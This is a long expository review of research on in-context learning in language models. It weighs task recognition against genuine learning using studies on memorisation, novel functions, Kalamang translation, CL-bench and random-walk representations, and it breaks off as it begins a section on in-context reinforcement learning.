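The flat line for recognition is hard to interpret. In a two-way task, about half of all random labels are wrong, which doesn't hurt a model that ignores the pairing of inputs and labels but misleads one that has begun to learn from it. Larger models might be better at recognising the task and also easier to mislead, and the two effects could cancel out. The random-label prompts also kept phrases such as "The sentiment is", which reveal the task by themselves, so extra examples had little to add.

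A model that sorts reviews under the abstract labels "0" and "1" has learned new names for the categories, but it could probably already tell a good review from a bad one. Pan and colleagues concede that models may be mapping the new labels back to concepts from training, which would make this an advanced form of recognition. The improvement was also weaker on the harder datasets, where the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

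Later experiments suggest that examples do both. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) found that predictions almost always depend on the labels in the prompt, and that a model can learn truly novel tasks from examples. They also found that models struggle to fully overcome preferences acquired in training and do not give equal weight to all the information in the prompt. These results fit poorly with the view that a model only selects among skills it already has, and with the view that it learns from examples the way a statistical method would.

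### How much is recall?

Some apparent learning may come from text that the model memorised in training. Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, tested this on GPT-4 with four public datasets chosen because they were in its training data. They showed the model the first part of each item and counted how often it reproduced the rest exactly or almost exactly. With no examples of other items in the prompt, it did so for 11% to 16.5% of items, depending on the dataset. The range rose to 18% to 63.5% with 25 or 50 examples, and to 24% to 75% with 100 or 200. Removing the labels from the examples made little difference on three of the datasets.

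Golchin and colleagues then compared this recall with accuracy on the real tasks. On three datasets the two rose together, with correlations between 0.88 and 1.00, but on the fourth, RTE, the correlation was −0.30. Each correlation seems to be based on only five prompt lengths. Two quantities that both jump when the first examples are added and then level off will correlate strongly over five points, even if neither causes the other.

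WNLI has the highest recall of the datasets and is also the one where recall is hardest to tell from reasoning. Its items pair a sentence containing an ambiguous pronoun with a claim about whom the pronoun means. One item begins "Pete envies Martin although he is very successful", and the missing piece is "Pete is very successful". After a few examples, a reader who had never seen the item could guess that the missing piece is the last clause with one of the two names in place of "he", and the label rules out the other name. When Golchin and colleagues removed the labels, matches on WNLI fell by as much as 22.5 points. They attribute the drop to first sentences that occur in the dataset with two different continuations. The dataset does contain such sentences, but a model working out the answer from the format would show the same drop.

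Recall still explains part of the success on popular benchmarks. GPT-4 was more accurate on the items it could reproduce than on the others in nearly every condition, including with no examples. Measuring learning from examples therefore requires tasks that cannot have been in the training data.

There is also a theoretical argument for recognition. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) assume, as Xie and colleagues did, that the training text is a mixture of many hidden tasks. They prove that a model with fixed weights can then pick up any of these tasks efficiently from examples in its prompt, and describe the process as "more about identifying the task than about learning it". Like Xie and colleagues' theorem, theirs covers only tasks that were in the training mixture.

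### New functions and random tokens

Testing a model on newly invented tasks is one way to rule out memory. In 2022, Garg and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on prompts that each listed points from a different, randomly drawn linear function. The trained network predicted values of new linear functions about as accurately as least squares, the standard method for fitting a line. Its weights could not have stored the new functions, so they must have held a method for fitting them. But the network was trained only on such prompts, so the result does not show whether training on ordinary text produces anything similar.

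Other researchers proposed that a transformer reading examples is in effect running *gradient descent*, the step-by-step adjustment used in training, on a small model inside its own activity. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Position*, compared in-context learning with real gradient descent and found that the two change a model's outputs differently and respond differently to changes in the dataset, the model and the number of examples. Shen and colleagues call the equivalence an open hypothesis. This dispute is about the mechanism, since learning from context does not need to work like training to count as learning.

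*Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) tested this question on models trained on ordinary text. It used Pythia, a family of open models with published snapshots from different stages of training, and several tasks built from randomly chosen tokens. In one task, the prompt shows short rows of unrelated tokens, each followed by the token from a fixed position in the row. For example, "40 ids node" is followed by "ids", and "Tim crane yes" by "crane". The model has to apply the same rule to a new row. These random sequences are very unlikely to have appeared in training, yet the models could detect and follow such patterns.

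The models did worse when the patterns used rarer tokens. A program that returns the second token of a row would work for any tokens, so Niu and colleagues conclude that the models are not running an independent symbolic algorithm either. They present the models' success on random tokens as a refutation of Golchin and colleagues. It would refute the claim that memory explains all in-context learning, but Golchin and colleagues claimed only that memory is one factor.

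Numerical functions allow a more exact comparison, because statisticians know how well the best possible learner would do. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, drew random functions of one to four variables from a *Gaussian process*, a recipe for generating functions with a chosen degree of smoothness. They showed three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-3 model up to 49 noisy points from a function and asked for its value at a new point. They compared the models with a regression method given the recipe and with the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the value of the closest point in the prompt.

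The models' errors were generally close to those of the regression method and were well below those of the nearest-neighbour rule. The models with 14 and 32 billion weights performed similarly, and both did better than the one with 8 billion.

The second comparison, with the nearest-neighbour rule, sets a low standard. In the settings that Akata and colleagues give, the functions vary around zero with a variance of 0.001, and the noise adds another 0.001, so a model that ignored the examples and always answered zero would have an average squared error of 0.002. The nearest-neighbour rule can do no better, because even if the closest point lay at exactly the right input, the rule would copy that point's noise and then face fresh noise in the answer, which also makes 0.002. The closeness to the regression method is much better evidence, especially since the errors fell faster with more points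 when the functions were smooth, which is when there is most to learn from the points. For some rough functions the models even beat the regression method. No learner can do that on average if the regression method knows exactly how the functions were generated, so chance or the fitting of the baseline must account for it.

Those functions did not exist before the researchers drew them, so a general-purpose model can pick up a mapping from its prompt that training never supplied, at least for smooth numerical functions. Training still shapes what it picks up. Akata and colleagues found that the models' guesses suited jagged functions better than smooth ones, although the regression method's guesses showed the same pattern, and correcting for this weakened the result. Further training on smooth functions made the models' guesses smoother.

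### Learning in the mathematical sense

It might seem that a definition of learning would settle the argument. de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, a paper accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, starts from the one most common in computer science, called *probably approximately correct* learning. A learner sees labelled examples drawn from a distribution P and then labels new items drawn from a distribution Q. It has learned the task if, for any choice of P and Q,

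Pr[error ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ,

where ε and δ are both below one half. Nothing in the definition requires the learner to store anything, so a language model with examples in its prompt can qualify with its weights unchanged.

The definition doesn't depend on how the learner gets its answers. A program that stores a thousand ready-made classifiers and uses the examples to choose one would count as learning any of the thousand. This is how Wies and colleagues, who use the same framework, can prove that models learn tasks efficiently in context and still describe the process as identification. The definition does set a demanding test, because the learner must still work when the new items come from a different distribution than the examples.

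de Wynter applied the test to four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE) on nine tasks built from artificial strings, mazes, graphs and vending-machine transactions. Prompts contained between 0 and 100 examples, and they varied from bare examples to descriptions of the task, step-by-step reasoning and automatically tuned instructions. The test sets moved progressively further from the distribution of the examples. Altogether the experiment collected 1.89 million predictions per model. de Wynter also made 5% of the labels wrong on purpose, so that a model that had learned the true rule could score at most 95%.

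These are the best average scores across the models for any single prompt type and length on six of the tasks, alongside the best score from three conventional machine-learning methods. Some models ran out of tokens on the reversed-string and stack tasks, so those two averages cover fewer than four models.

| Task | Language models | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|
| Does the string contain "abcabb"? | 94% | 87% |
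| Is the vending machine's final balance right? | 81% | 84% |
| Does the string have an even number of 0s? | 80% | 95% |
| Do these operations on a stack give this result? | 73% | 72% |
| Is one half of the string the other half reversed? | 61% | 72% |
| What is the vending machine's final balance? | 16% | not run |

These results include evidence of learning. Scores rose with more examples, and the best averages mostly needed 50 to 100, far more than it should take to identify a familiar task. In one set of prompts, de Wynter replaced the task description with random words. Those prompts scored badly with few examples, but with enough they came close to the prompts with a proper description, so the examples must have supplied the task.

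One control, however, suggests that the examples did not teach GPT-4o the task. When every example in its prompt had the negative label, average accuracy was at least as high as with the usual mixture of labels. Such examples show what negative items look like but not where positives begin. When the prompt described the task, GPT-4o presumably relied on that description and on what it already knew.

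de Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning, but not a robust form of it. Scores fell as the test items moved away from the examples, and they fell fastest with step-by-step prompts, which were often the most accurate. Closely related tasks also got very different scores. Finding "abcabb" and checking a route through a maze both require only a simple machine with a fixed number of states, yet their best averages differ by 31 points. A learner that had worked out the underlying rules should be more consistent.

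Some of the bad scores have less to do with learning than with answer format. One type of prompt averaged 9% on a yes/no question, where guessing would get about half right, evidently because the model answered in a form that the scoring program could not read. De Wynter counted such answers as wrong. The comparison with conventional methods is also uneven, since those had 2,000 training examples and the language models had at most 100. The effect of the shift in distribution is less clear than the conclusion implies, because the fitted slope for step-by-step prompts was −1.4 with a spread of 1.9. The study also leaves out reasoning models, which de Wynter expects to do better but to show the same kinds of weakness.

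### What in training produces the ability

Developers train large models on ordinary text rather than the rows of labelled examples that Garg and colleagues used, so something in that text must teach the models to use examples. Research on small transformers has pointed to several properties of the training data. Names and topics come in bursts, so one word appears many times in a single document and rarely elsewhere. The same item can carry different labels in different places, and many items are rare. All three properties make earlier text useful for predicting what comes next. A model can store the capital of France in its weights, but the preceding pages are a better source of information about a minor character in an obscure novel. Niu and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about which property matters most, and that some think it is repetition within the training text.

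*In-context* learning means answering from information in the prompt, while *in-weight* learning means answering from what training stored. The two can compete, and in small transformers the ability to use context can appear during training and later fade. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) shows the competition in a language model. When told that someone called Trrrrqe lives in Kjheergg and asked where Trrrrqe lives, the original model answers "Kjheergg" with a probability above 99.9%. A fine-tuned version answers "Qtbnaaa" with almost complete certainty, presumably because fine-tuning had attached that city to the name. For another name it prefers the wrong city by about 64% to 16%, and for some it still answers correctly. So training can strengthen or damage the ability to learn from context.

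Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, looked for a similar competition between recognition and learning. They took snapshots of open models at regular points in training and, like Pan and colleagues, measured accuracy with random labels and with abstract labels. They counted competition whenever one score rose and the other fell by more than one percentage point each. Every model showed competition, some in more than half of the intervals between snapshots. Models with more intense competition on average tended to end up worse at in-context learning (correlation −0.591). Larger models showed competition earlier in training but less of it, and Wang and colleagues suggest that a bigger network has room to give each ability its own resources.

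The evidence is weaker than the word "competition" implies. Two scores that fluctuated independently, each as likely to rise as to fall, would move in opposite directions half the time, so a rate a little above one half is close to chance. Wang and colleagues list eleven models, and a correlation across eleven points has to reach about 0.60 in absolute value to pass the usual test of statistical significance.

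It is better established that the two abilities are partly separate inside the network. Each layer of a transformer has several *attention heads*, each with its own attention pattern. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that removing certain heads destroys a model's recognition of the task, while removing a different set mainly lowers its accuracy. The recognition heads align the model's internal state with the set of possible labels, and the learning heads then turn it towards the right label. Both sets are active in an ordinary prompt, which would explain why so many experiments find a mixture of recognition and learning.

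### How many labels a task needs

Recognizing a known task and learning a new one differ in degree, and the amount of information in the examples is one way to measure that difference. A yes/no label carries at most one bit. Suppose a model already knows 1,000 equally likely tasks that sort items into "yes" and "no". Identifying one of them takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits, so the prompt needs at least ten labels. Ten are enough only if each example splits the remaining tasks about evenly.

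At the other extreme, if coin tosses decide the labels, each label takes one bit to specify, so the prompt for 1,000 items must include all 1,000 labels. Even a perfect learner that has seen 900 of them can only guess the other 100.

There are many cases in between, depending on how much the model already has:

| What the weights already supply | Possible tasks | Fewest yes/no labels |
|---|---|---|
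| 1,000 complete tasks | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1,000 yes/no features, of which the task combines three by some logical rule | about 36 billion | 36 |
| Ten measurements of each of 1,000 items, which the task adds up with unknown weights | about 5 × 10²¹ | 73 |
| Nothing that helps | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1,000 |

In the second row, training has covered every feature but perhaps none of the 36 billion combinations. This seems to be neither recognition, because training need not have included the task, nor learning from scratch, because 36 labels are enough only for a model that already has the features. Niu and colleagues include a task of this sort, in which the prompt asks the model to imagine that Canada and Germany have swapped capitals and to name Germany's. To answer correctly, the model has to combine the swap described in the prompt with the fact, stored in its weights, that Canada's capital is Ottawa.

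These are minimum numbers of labels, and real prompts also contain other information. The text of sixteen film reviews already suggests a task about films, which is why random labels did so little harm in small models. A sentence naming the task can replace all ten labels in the first row. However, a model that misjudges some of its examples needs more of them.

The experiments with abstract labels fall near the top of the table. A model that already sorts reviews into good and bad needs only one bit to learn whether "0" means good. One dataset Pan and colleagues used has six question types, and there are 720 ways to assign six symbols to them, which is about 9.5 bits. Identifying the right way to sort the items, among the many a model might know, adds perhaps ten more. The largest models needed about sixteen examples to match their performance with true labels, which is consistent with mostly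 choosing among tasks they already know.

The same arithmetic limits how much the labels can have contributed to any success. A model that sorts reviews correctly after sixteen yes/no labels got at most sixteen bits from them. Sixteen bits can single out one task from 65,536, but they are far too few to describe how an unhappy reviewer writes.

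## Can a model pick up knowledge from its context that training never gave it?

A 500-page book in the prompt can supply far more of an ability than sixteen labels can, but only a test on material absent from training can show that the ability came from the book. Researchers have run such tests with a language that has almost no written record, laws and games that experts invented for the purpose, and ordinary words in an arbitrary new arrangement.

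### A language from one book

Kalamang is a recently documented language that hardly appears in the text language models learn from. In 2024, Tanzer and colleagues gave models a Kalamang grammar in their context and asked them to translate to and from English. They reported that the models could learn to translate using this one book, though only at a basic level. Petrov and colleagues had predicted that in-context learning would probably fail at this.

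The grammar could have helped through its explanations of how Kalamang works, which make up most of it, or through its more than a thousand example sentences with English translations. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) gave the explanations and the examples separately to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model whose context could hold a million tokens. They scored its translations of 100 test sentences with CHRF++, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short runs of letters and words a translation shares with a human one.

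| Material in the prompt | Approximate length in words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's translated examples | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

Without any material, Gemini scored below a simple program that looks up each word in a dictionary. The program scored 18.9 translating into Kalamang and 18.2 into English. The grammar came out in 2022, so Gemini may have seen it in training, but Gemini's low scores suggest it retained little. Most of the ability shown in the lower rows therefore came from the prompt. Petrov and colleagues' prediction looks too pessimistic, unless anything short of fluency counts as failure. For a rough comparison, Gemini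 scored 42.5 translating into Nepali, a language it had seen in training, with no help.

The explanations contributed very little of this. Adding them to the examples raised the score into Kalamang by 3.6 points and lowered the score into English by 0.3. When Aycock and colleagues formatted the examples more clearly, with a word-by-word gloss between each sentence and its translation, the whole book's advantage into Kalamang shrank to 0.7 points. The word list alone produced about three quarters of the whole book's improvement. Across all the prompts, the score rose with the share of the test sentences' words that appeared in the prompt, but the prompt's length did not predict it. The best method with a short prompt used software to pick, for each word in the sentence, five example sentences containing similar strings of letters. It needed about 800 words of prompt and scored 38.9 into Kalamang,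 more than the whole book.

Gemini thus seems to have learned mainly which Kalamang words match which English ones, rather than the grammar. Word meanings are nearly arbitrary, so a model can't work them out from general knowledge, but a list of a few thousand word pairs fits easily into a long context.

The evidence against the usefulness of the explanations has some weaknesses. A grammar makes its points by referring to examples, so the explanations are hard for anyone to follow without them. The book is also a technical description for linguists, not a textbook for learners. CHRF++ mostly rewards the right words, so it favours vocabulary.

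Aycock and colleagues partly answer this last objection by testing grammar more directly. In one test, Gemini had to label each part of a Kalamang word with its meaning or grammatical role. It got 45.4% right with the translated examples, 40.1% with the whole book and 21.0% with the explanations alone. Always giving the most frequent label got 44.0%, so even the best of Gemini's scores shows little grasp of the grammar. Replacing the explanations with a list of the language's features from a linguistic database, such as its rules on word order, raised the score to 46.1%. With the same list, Gemini was also up to three points better at telling real sentences from scrambled ones than with the examples alone. These small gains on small tests leave open whether a stronger model than Gemini 1.5 Flash could use the book as a linguist does.

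For languages that Gemini had already seen in training, the books mostly did not help. A grammar of Guarani lowered its score for translation into Guarani from 26.6 to 22.2 and into English from 41.3 to 38.7, and a grammar of Nepali made almost no difference.

### The same sentences as training data

On the usual view that a prompt only selects skills the model already has, learning a new language should require fine-tuning. Aycock and colleagues used the same 1,200 or so sentence pairs from the book both as a prompt and as training data, so the two methods can be compared.

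They first fine-tuned NLLB, a translation model with 1.3 billion weights, which took an hour on one graphics processor. It scored 34.2 translating into Kalamang, against 26.6 for Gemini with the sentences in its context. Gemini did better into English, scoring 33.1 against 28.6 for NLLB. These scores don't isolate the effect of the learning method, because the models also differ. Gemini is a much more general system than NLLB and has a far better command of English.

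Gemini scored 6 to 12 points lower after fine-tuning on the sentences than with the same sentences in its context. Aycock and colleagues suspect that its extensive earlier training to follow instructions interfered. Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller open model from Meta, did better with fine-tuning when translating into Kalamang, scoring 18.5 with no Kalamang in its prompt, against 7.3 with the sentences in its context. Into English, it scored about the same with the sentences in its context (22.9) as after fine-tuning (23.0). However, the fine-tuned Llama started from the raw model and the prompted one from the version trained to follow instructions, so they differed in more than how they received the sentences. Adding glossed examples to the fine-tuned model's context raised its scores to 28.8 into Kalamang and 33.1 into English, so combining the two methods can improve on fine-tuning alone.

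The results cover only one language and three models, so they can't settle which method is better in general, but they do count against the idea that fine-tuning adds knowledge while context only reveals it. A plausible explanation for the difference between Gemini and Llama is that a model that uses long contexts well can look up a rare word exactly, while fine-tuning on 1,200 sentences exposes it to that word only a few times. A smaller model that uses long contexts poorly gains more from training. Knowledge gained through fine-tuning stays in the weights, whereas Gemini loses its knowledge of Kalamang when the book leaves its context.

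### Invented laws and rules

Translation from one book tests one narrow kind of learning. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a team from the Chinese company Tencent and Fudan University, built a much broader test called CL-bench. Experts wrote 500 contexts, which average about 10,400 tokens and run to 65,000, with 1,899 tasks based on them. Each context and its tasks took about 20 hours of expert work. To keep the necessary knowledge out of the models' reach, the experts invented it, altered real material such as historical events or scientific definitions, or drew on very recent or obscure sources. The tasks fall into four families:

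- *Domain knowledge reasoning* gives the model specialised knowledge, such as the laws and past cases of a fictional country, and asks it to decide a new case.
- *Rule system application* gives it a formal system, such as a new game or programming language, to play or write in.
- *Procedural task execution* gives it a manual or workflow to carry out.
- *Empirical discovery and simulation* gives it data or a simulated environment, and it has to find the pattern and use it.

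For every task, the experts also wrote a list of yes/no checks, about 17 on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 grades each answer against these checks, and a task counts as solved only if the answer passes all of them. More than half the tasks come in a series in which later tasks depend on earlier ones.

When Dou and colleagues removed the contexts, the model they tested solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so hardly any were answerable from training. With the contexts, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average. GPT-5.1 did best at 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 21.1%, while GPT-5.1's successor, GPT-5.2, scored only 18.1%. GPT-5.1 solved about a quarter of the tasks in each of the first three families and 18.1% in empirical discovery.

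Later models have improved on this somewhat. In late May 2026, the newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest* listed GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting as the new leader with 27.9% (Doroshenko, 2026). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked eighth of 36 entries with 20.8%. Developers have released stronger models since May, so 27.9% isn't the current limit. The scores on Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page come from the same public leaderboard, so they don't independently confirm these results.

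These percentages make the models look worse at learning than they are. A model that passed each check 95% of the time, independently, would solve about 42% of tasks with 17 checks. The judge's mistakes also lower the highest score a model can get. Dou and colleagues found that people agreed with more than 90% of GPT-5.1's judgements in a sample of 100 answers. If the judge wrongly failed 2% of the checks that an answer met, a perfect answer to a 17-check task would pass 71% of the time.

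In one example, the context documents the software for a fleet of delivery drones. A user wants to send hazardous material to Sector 4 with drone D-998 in gusting wind, and tells the model to skip the safety checks by calling a function that isn't in the documentation. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to call it. But the safe procedure it offered instead left out the mandatory airspace request and didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination, so it passed only two of the task's four checks and failed the task.

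### What the models miss

In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (July 2026), Zhong, Li and colleagues tested whether these failures might occur because models don't find the right passage in a long context. They ran GPT-5.1 with twelve methods that other researchers had proposed. Some search the context for relevant passages or reorganise it into summaries or graphs. Others make the model criticise its own draft or write a checklist for it. GPT-5.1 solved 22.55% of the tasks without any of these methods. The best method reached 23.33%, and most did slightly worse than no method at all.

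The twelve scores are all multiples of a third of a percentage point, which suggests that Zhong and colleagues ran these methods on a sample of about 300 tasks, while the direct prompt covered all 1,899. On a sample of that size, chance typically shifts a score by about two points. The comparison therefore makes large gains from better searching unlikely, but it can't rule out modest ones.

GPT-5.1 passed 76% of the individual checks, even though it solved so few tasks. In 281 cases it missed a task by a single check, and three quarters of those checks concerned a local rule rather than a fact. Suppose a 40,000-token context describes a stream of events, and the user asks for a log of anything unusual. The context includes a rule that a missing event number requires a particular warning label, spelled exactly. A model that notices the missing number but describes it in its own words fails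 the task, even though it understood the events.

Zhong and colleagues sorted all the checks by whether they tested the facts in an answer or its compliance with rules. They classed 55.4% as rule checks and 22.6% as fact checks, and the rest were too ambiguous to classify. The division is a little artificial, since in a fictional legal system the rules are the knowledge to be learned. A more informative finding is that the user's request hints at only about a quarter of the rules, although 95.5% of them can be traced to the context. Searching for passages related to the request will tend to miss the rules it doesn't hint at.

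They then had the model list every requirement in the context, write its answer with the list in view, check the answer against the list, and fix any faults. GPT-5.1 rose from 22.55% to 28.14% on the full set of tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from 16.14% to 22.31%, and Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model from Alibaba, from 14.14% to 19.42%. The content of the lists mattered, because using a list from a different task lowered GPT-5.1's score below its starting point, and a round of general criticism with the same amount of computing brought no improvement. However, the model also saw example lists from other CL-bench tasks, which could have shown it what these experts tend to check, so some of the gain might not carry over to work that isn't graded this way.

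The lists covered 94.4% of the rules that the experts had written checks for, so GPT-5.1 could evidently find almost everything it needed when it looked. Even with the list in its context, it passed only 81% of all the checks. A model can miss a requirement, or find it and still fail to act on it.

### New neighbours for familiar words

CL-bench measures only a model's answers, but other experiments examine its internal *representations*. At each layer of a network, every token has a representation, a long list of numbers that later layers use. Words with related meanings usually have similar representations because training has arranged them that way. In *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether a prompt could change this arrangement.

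They placed sixteen common, unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. Then they took a random walk, moving at each step to a word directly above, below or beside the current one, and wrote down each word along the way. The prompt was this list of words, with no map or explanation, and the model had to continue it with a valid next step. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B.

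Park and colleagues averaged each word's representation over the most recent 50 tokens and plotted the averages in two dimensions. With a short walk, the words showed no pattern. As the walk got longer, the sixteen points formed a grid, with each word near its new neighbours. In another experiment, they placed words on a ring with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides. The two words were close together in an early layer but at opposite ends by layer 26.

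To measure this rearrangement they used a quantity called *Dirichlet energy*:

E = Σ A(i, j) · ‖h_i − h_j‖², summing over all pairs of words i and j,

where h_i is the representation of word i, and A(i, j) is 1 if the two words are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar representations. Take four words in a line, and suppose each representation is a single number. If the numbers along the line are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the energy is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, counting each pair once. If they are 1, 4, 2 and 3, it is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. A model could also reach zero by giving every word the same representation, but the plots show that this didn't happen.

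The energy fell as the walk got longer. Shortly after it reached its minimum, the model quickly got better at choosing valid next steps. Park and colleagues also altered the representations along the main directions of the plot. This changed the model's ability to predict the next step, which is preliminary evidence that the model uses the arrangement to make its predictions.

The way the model's accuracy rose is fairly good evidence against a simpler explanation, that the model finds an earlier appearance of the current word and copies one of its neighbours. If words came up at random, the chance that a given word had already appeared after l words would be 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l, where n is the number of words on the map. On a ring of 50 words, copying would therefore be right 64% of the time after 50 words and 98% after 200. The model's accuracy instead rose slowly and then quickly, which fits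 neither this rule nor a version that requires the word to have appeared twice. However, a model that copied unreliably at first could also start slowly.

Meanings learned in training can persist when a prompt assigns new ones. A model's representations of the days of the week normally form a ring in calendar order. Park and colleagues used a prompt to place the seven days on a new ring in shuffled order. The calendar ring remained in the two directions along which the representations varied most, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model still made correct moves on the new ring, so the prompt had added a second arrangement without removing the one from training.

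### Encoding a structure and using it

A model's representations can encode information that the model never uses. Information is encoded if a researcher can find it in the representations, and used if it affects the model's output. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether models could use the map from a random walk for anything except continuing the walk.

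In four open models, three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, the representations also came to reflect the map. The models usually chose a legitimate next word when they continued the walk directly, as though they had written it themselves. They did much worse when the same walk was in the user's message and they had to give the next word in their reply, although the two conditions differed by only a few formatting tokens. The representations were about equally good in both conditions, and if anything slightly better in the one where the models did worse. A longer walk didn't help.

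In a harder test, the prompt followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two places below it on the grid, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. The two words in such a pair never appear next to each other in the walk, so the model can't copy the answer from it. The walk would also look the same if the grid were rotated, so the model has to reconstruct the grid and then use the examples to work out which way is down.

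The open models did poorly throughout. Their best results on two-step rules were around 40%, on the four-by-four grid, where a model guessing by elimination would be right a third of the time. Six examples use up twelve of the sixteen words, which leaves three possible answers besides the word in the question.

Some of the models could do the task when Lepori and colleagues replaced the walk with a plain list of each word's coordinates, getting more than 75% right on the small grid. Measurements of Dirichlet energy suggest that the models built a map during the walk but largely failed to carry it over to the next part of the prompt. A word's representation reflected the map during the walk, but much less so when the same word appeared in the examples of the rule.

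Four reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, did better in some conditions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 each saw 1,500 steps or pairs of neighbours. Some reached reasonable accuracy when the words formed a line, but accuracy collapsed on grids. The prompt contained more than enough information, since a four-by-four grid has only 24 pairs of neighbours and a 1,500-step walk crosses each about 60 times on average.

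The two Gemini models scored close to 100% when given the coordinates, so the rule itself wasn't the difficulty. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size, and the grading accepted this even if they put the words in the wrong places. Hints about the structure also improved their scores on the task. The models often seem to have recognised the grid but couldn't reliably work out where each word belonged. Written reasoning didn't consistently solve this. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse, but Flash sometimes did substantially better.

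All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may well reconstruct a grid easily. A reasoning model could also do it by listing every pair of neighbours and fitting them together, or by running a short program if it had the tools. The experiment shows that these models could have the information, and even represent it internally, without being able to use it.

### Which new knowledge carries over

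In both the Kalamang and grid experiments, models succeeded when they could get the answer from the prompt in a few steps, although examples worked in one and an explicit description in the other. Gemini 1.5 Flash learned Kalamang from examples and got almost nothing from the explanations, while models that failed to learn a grid from examples of its paths succeeded when the prompt stated the map outright. A translated sentence shows which word to use, and a list of coordinates shows where a word is. To use a grammar, a model must find several rules, combine them and apply them to a sentence it is still composing. To learn the grid from paths, it must assemble hundreds of small observations into a map before it can begin on the question.

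CL-bench's subcategory results partly support this. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks about legal and regulatory texts, which mostly require finding and applying an explicit provision, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. Most models solved fewer than 15% of the tasks about invented mathematical systems, where one step builds on another.

Dou and colleagues also conclude that finding a pattern in data is harder than applying a stated rule, but the evidence is mixed. On average, models solved about six percentage points fewer of the discovery tasks than of the others. However, the discovery tasks also had the longest contexts, and solving rates fell with length in every model family they examined. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data, well above its average for the whole test. The low scores came from tasks based on observational records and simulated environments.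 Perhaps experimental data is easier because the laws behind it resemble physics that the model learned in training. One CL-bench task concerns charged particles in a magnetic field, and a model that knows the relevant equations only has to identify the right one and fit its constants.

Models also have trouble learning from context that conflicts with their training, as the days of the week example shows. A new name for a new thing creates no such conflict, but a new meaning for a familiar word conflicts with what the weights already associate with it. The models that Kossen and colleagues tested had similar trouble with labelled examples.

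The results are hard to square with the stock reading. The models had no finished skill for translating Kalamang that a prompt could select, and models that solved under 1% of CL-bench's tasks from memory solved up to 28% with the contexts. The learner reading fits much better, though models learn some kinds of information more reliably than others. They pick up word pairs, definitions and explicit provisions well. Their answers often omit rules that the context mentions once, far from the question, and they are least reliable with structure that exists only as a pattern across many observations. When a person or the model writes that structure out as a list, it becomes the kind of explicit information that models handle well.

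## Can a model get better by trial and error within one context?

In the experiments so far, people supplied the useful material in the context, such as labelled reviews, a grammar or a map. A model can also gather material for itself by attempting a task, receiving a score, and trying again with the first attempt and its score still in the context. If the later attempts are better, the context has improved the model's performance without anyone writing a better prompt. Researchers agree that a fixed network can learn this way if its developers train it to. They disagree about whether ordinary language models can, and especially about whether the scores help these models or they only benefit from more attempts.

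### Trial and error with fixed weights

*Reinforcement learning* is learning by trial and error from a numerical signal called the *reward*. The learning program has a *policy*, a rule for which action to take in each situation, which it adjusts to get more reward. It has to divide its effort between *exploration*, trying actions whose value is still unknown, and *exploitation*, repeating whatever has brought the most reward so far.

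Usually the policy is a neural network, and the learning algorithm improves it by adjusting the weights. In *in-context reinforcement learning* the weights stay fixed, and the network chooses each action from

π_θ(action | situation, record),

where θ stands for the weights and the record lists earlier actions and their rewards. As the record grows, the same θ gives different probabilities to the actions. The policy has improved if the new probabilities earn more reward.

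A machine with two buttons shows why exploration matters. Button A pays out 60% of the time and button B 40%, but the player doesn't know this. A purely greedy player presses each button once and from then on always presses the one with the higher average. There is a 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 probability that A doesn't pay on its first press and B does. A's average is then 0, while B's always stays above 0 because B has paid once. The player therefore keeps pressing B forever, never learns that A is better, and gets about 20 fewer payouts per 100 presses than A would give.

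The total risk is higher than 0.16 because there is also a 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 probability that neither button pays at first. If the player breaks ties at random, B is the first to pay in 40% of those cases, which adds 0.096. Pressing each button more often before choosing reduces the risk only slowly. After ten presses of each, B is still ahead about 13% of the time, and it takes about fifty of each to bring this below 2%.

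Good algorithms for this problem therefore keep returning to options that have done badly. One standard method, *UCB*, adds a bonus to each option's average, and the bonus shrinks as the player tries that option more. Another, *Thompson sampling*, chooses each option with the probability that it is the best, given the results so far.

### Models trained on records of learning

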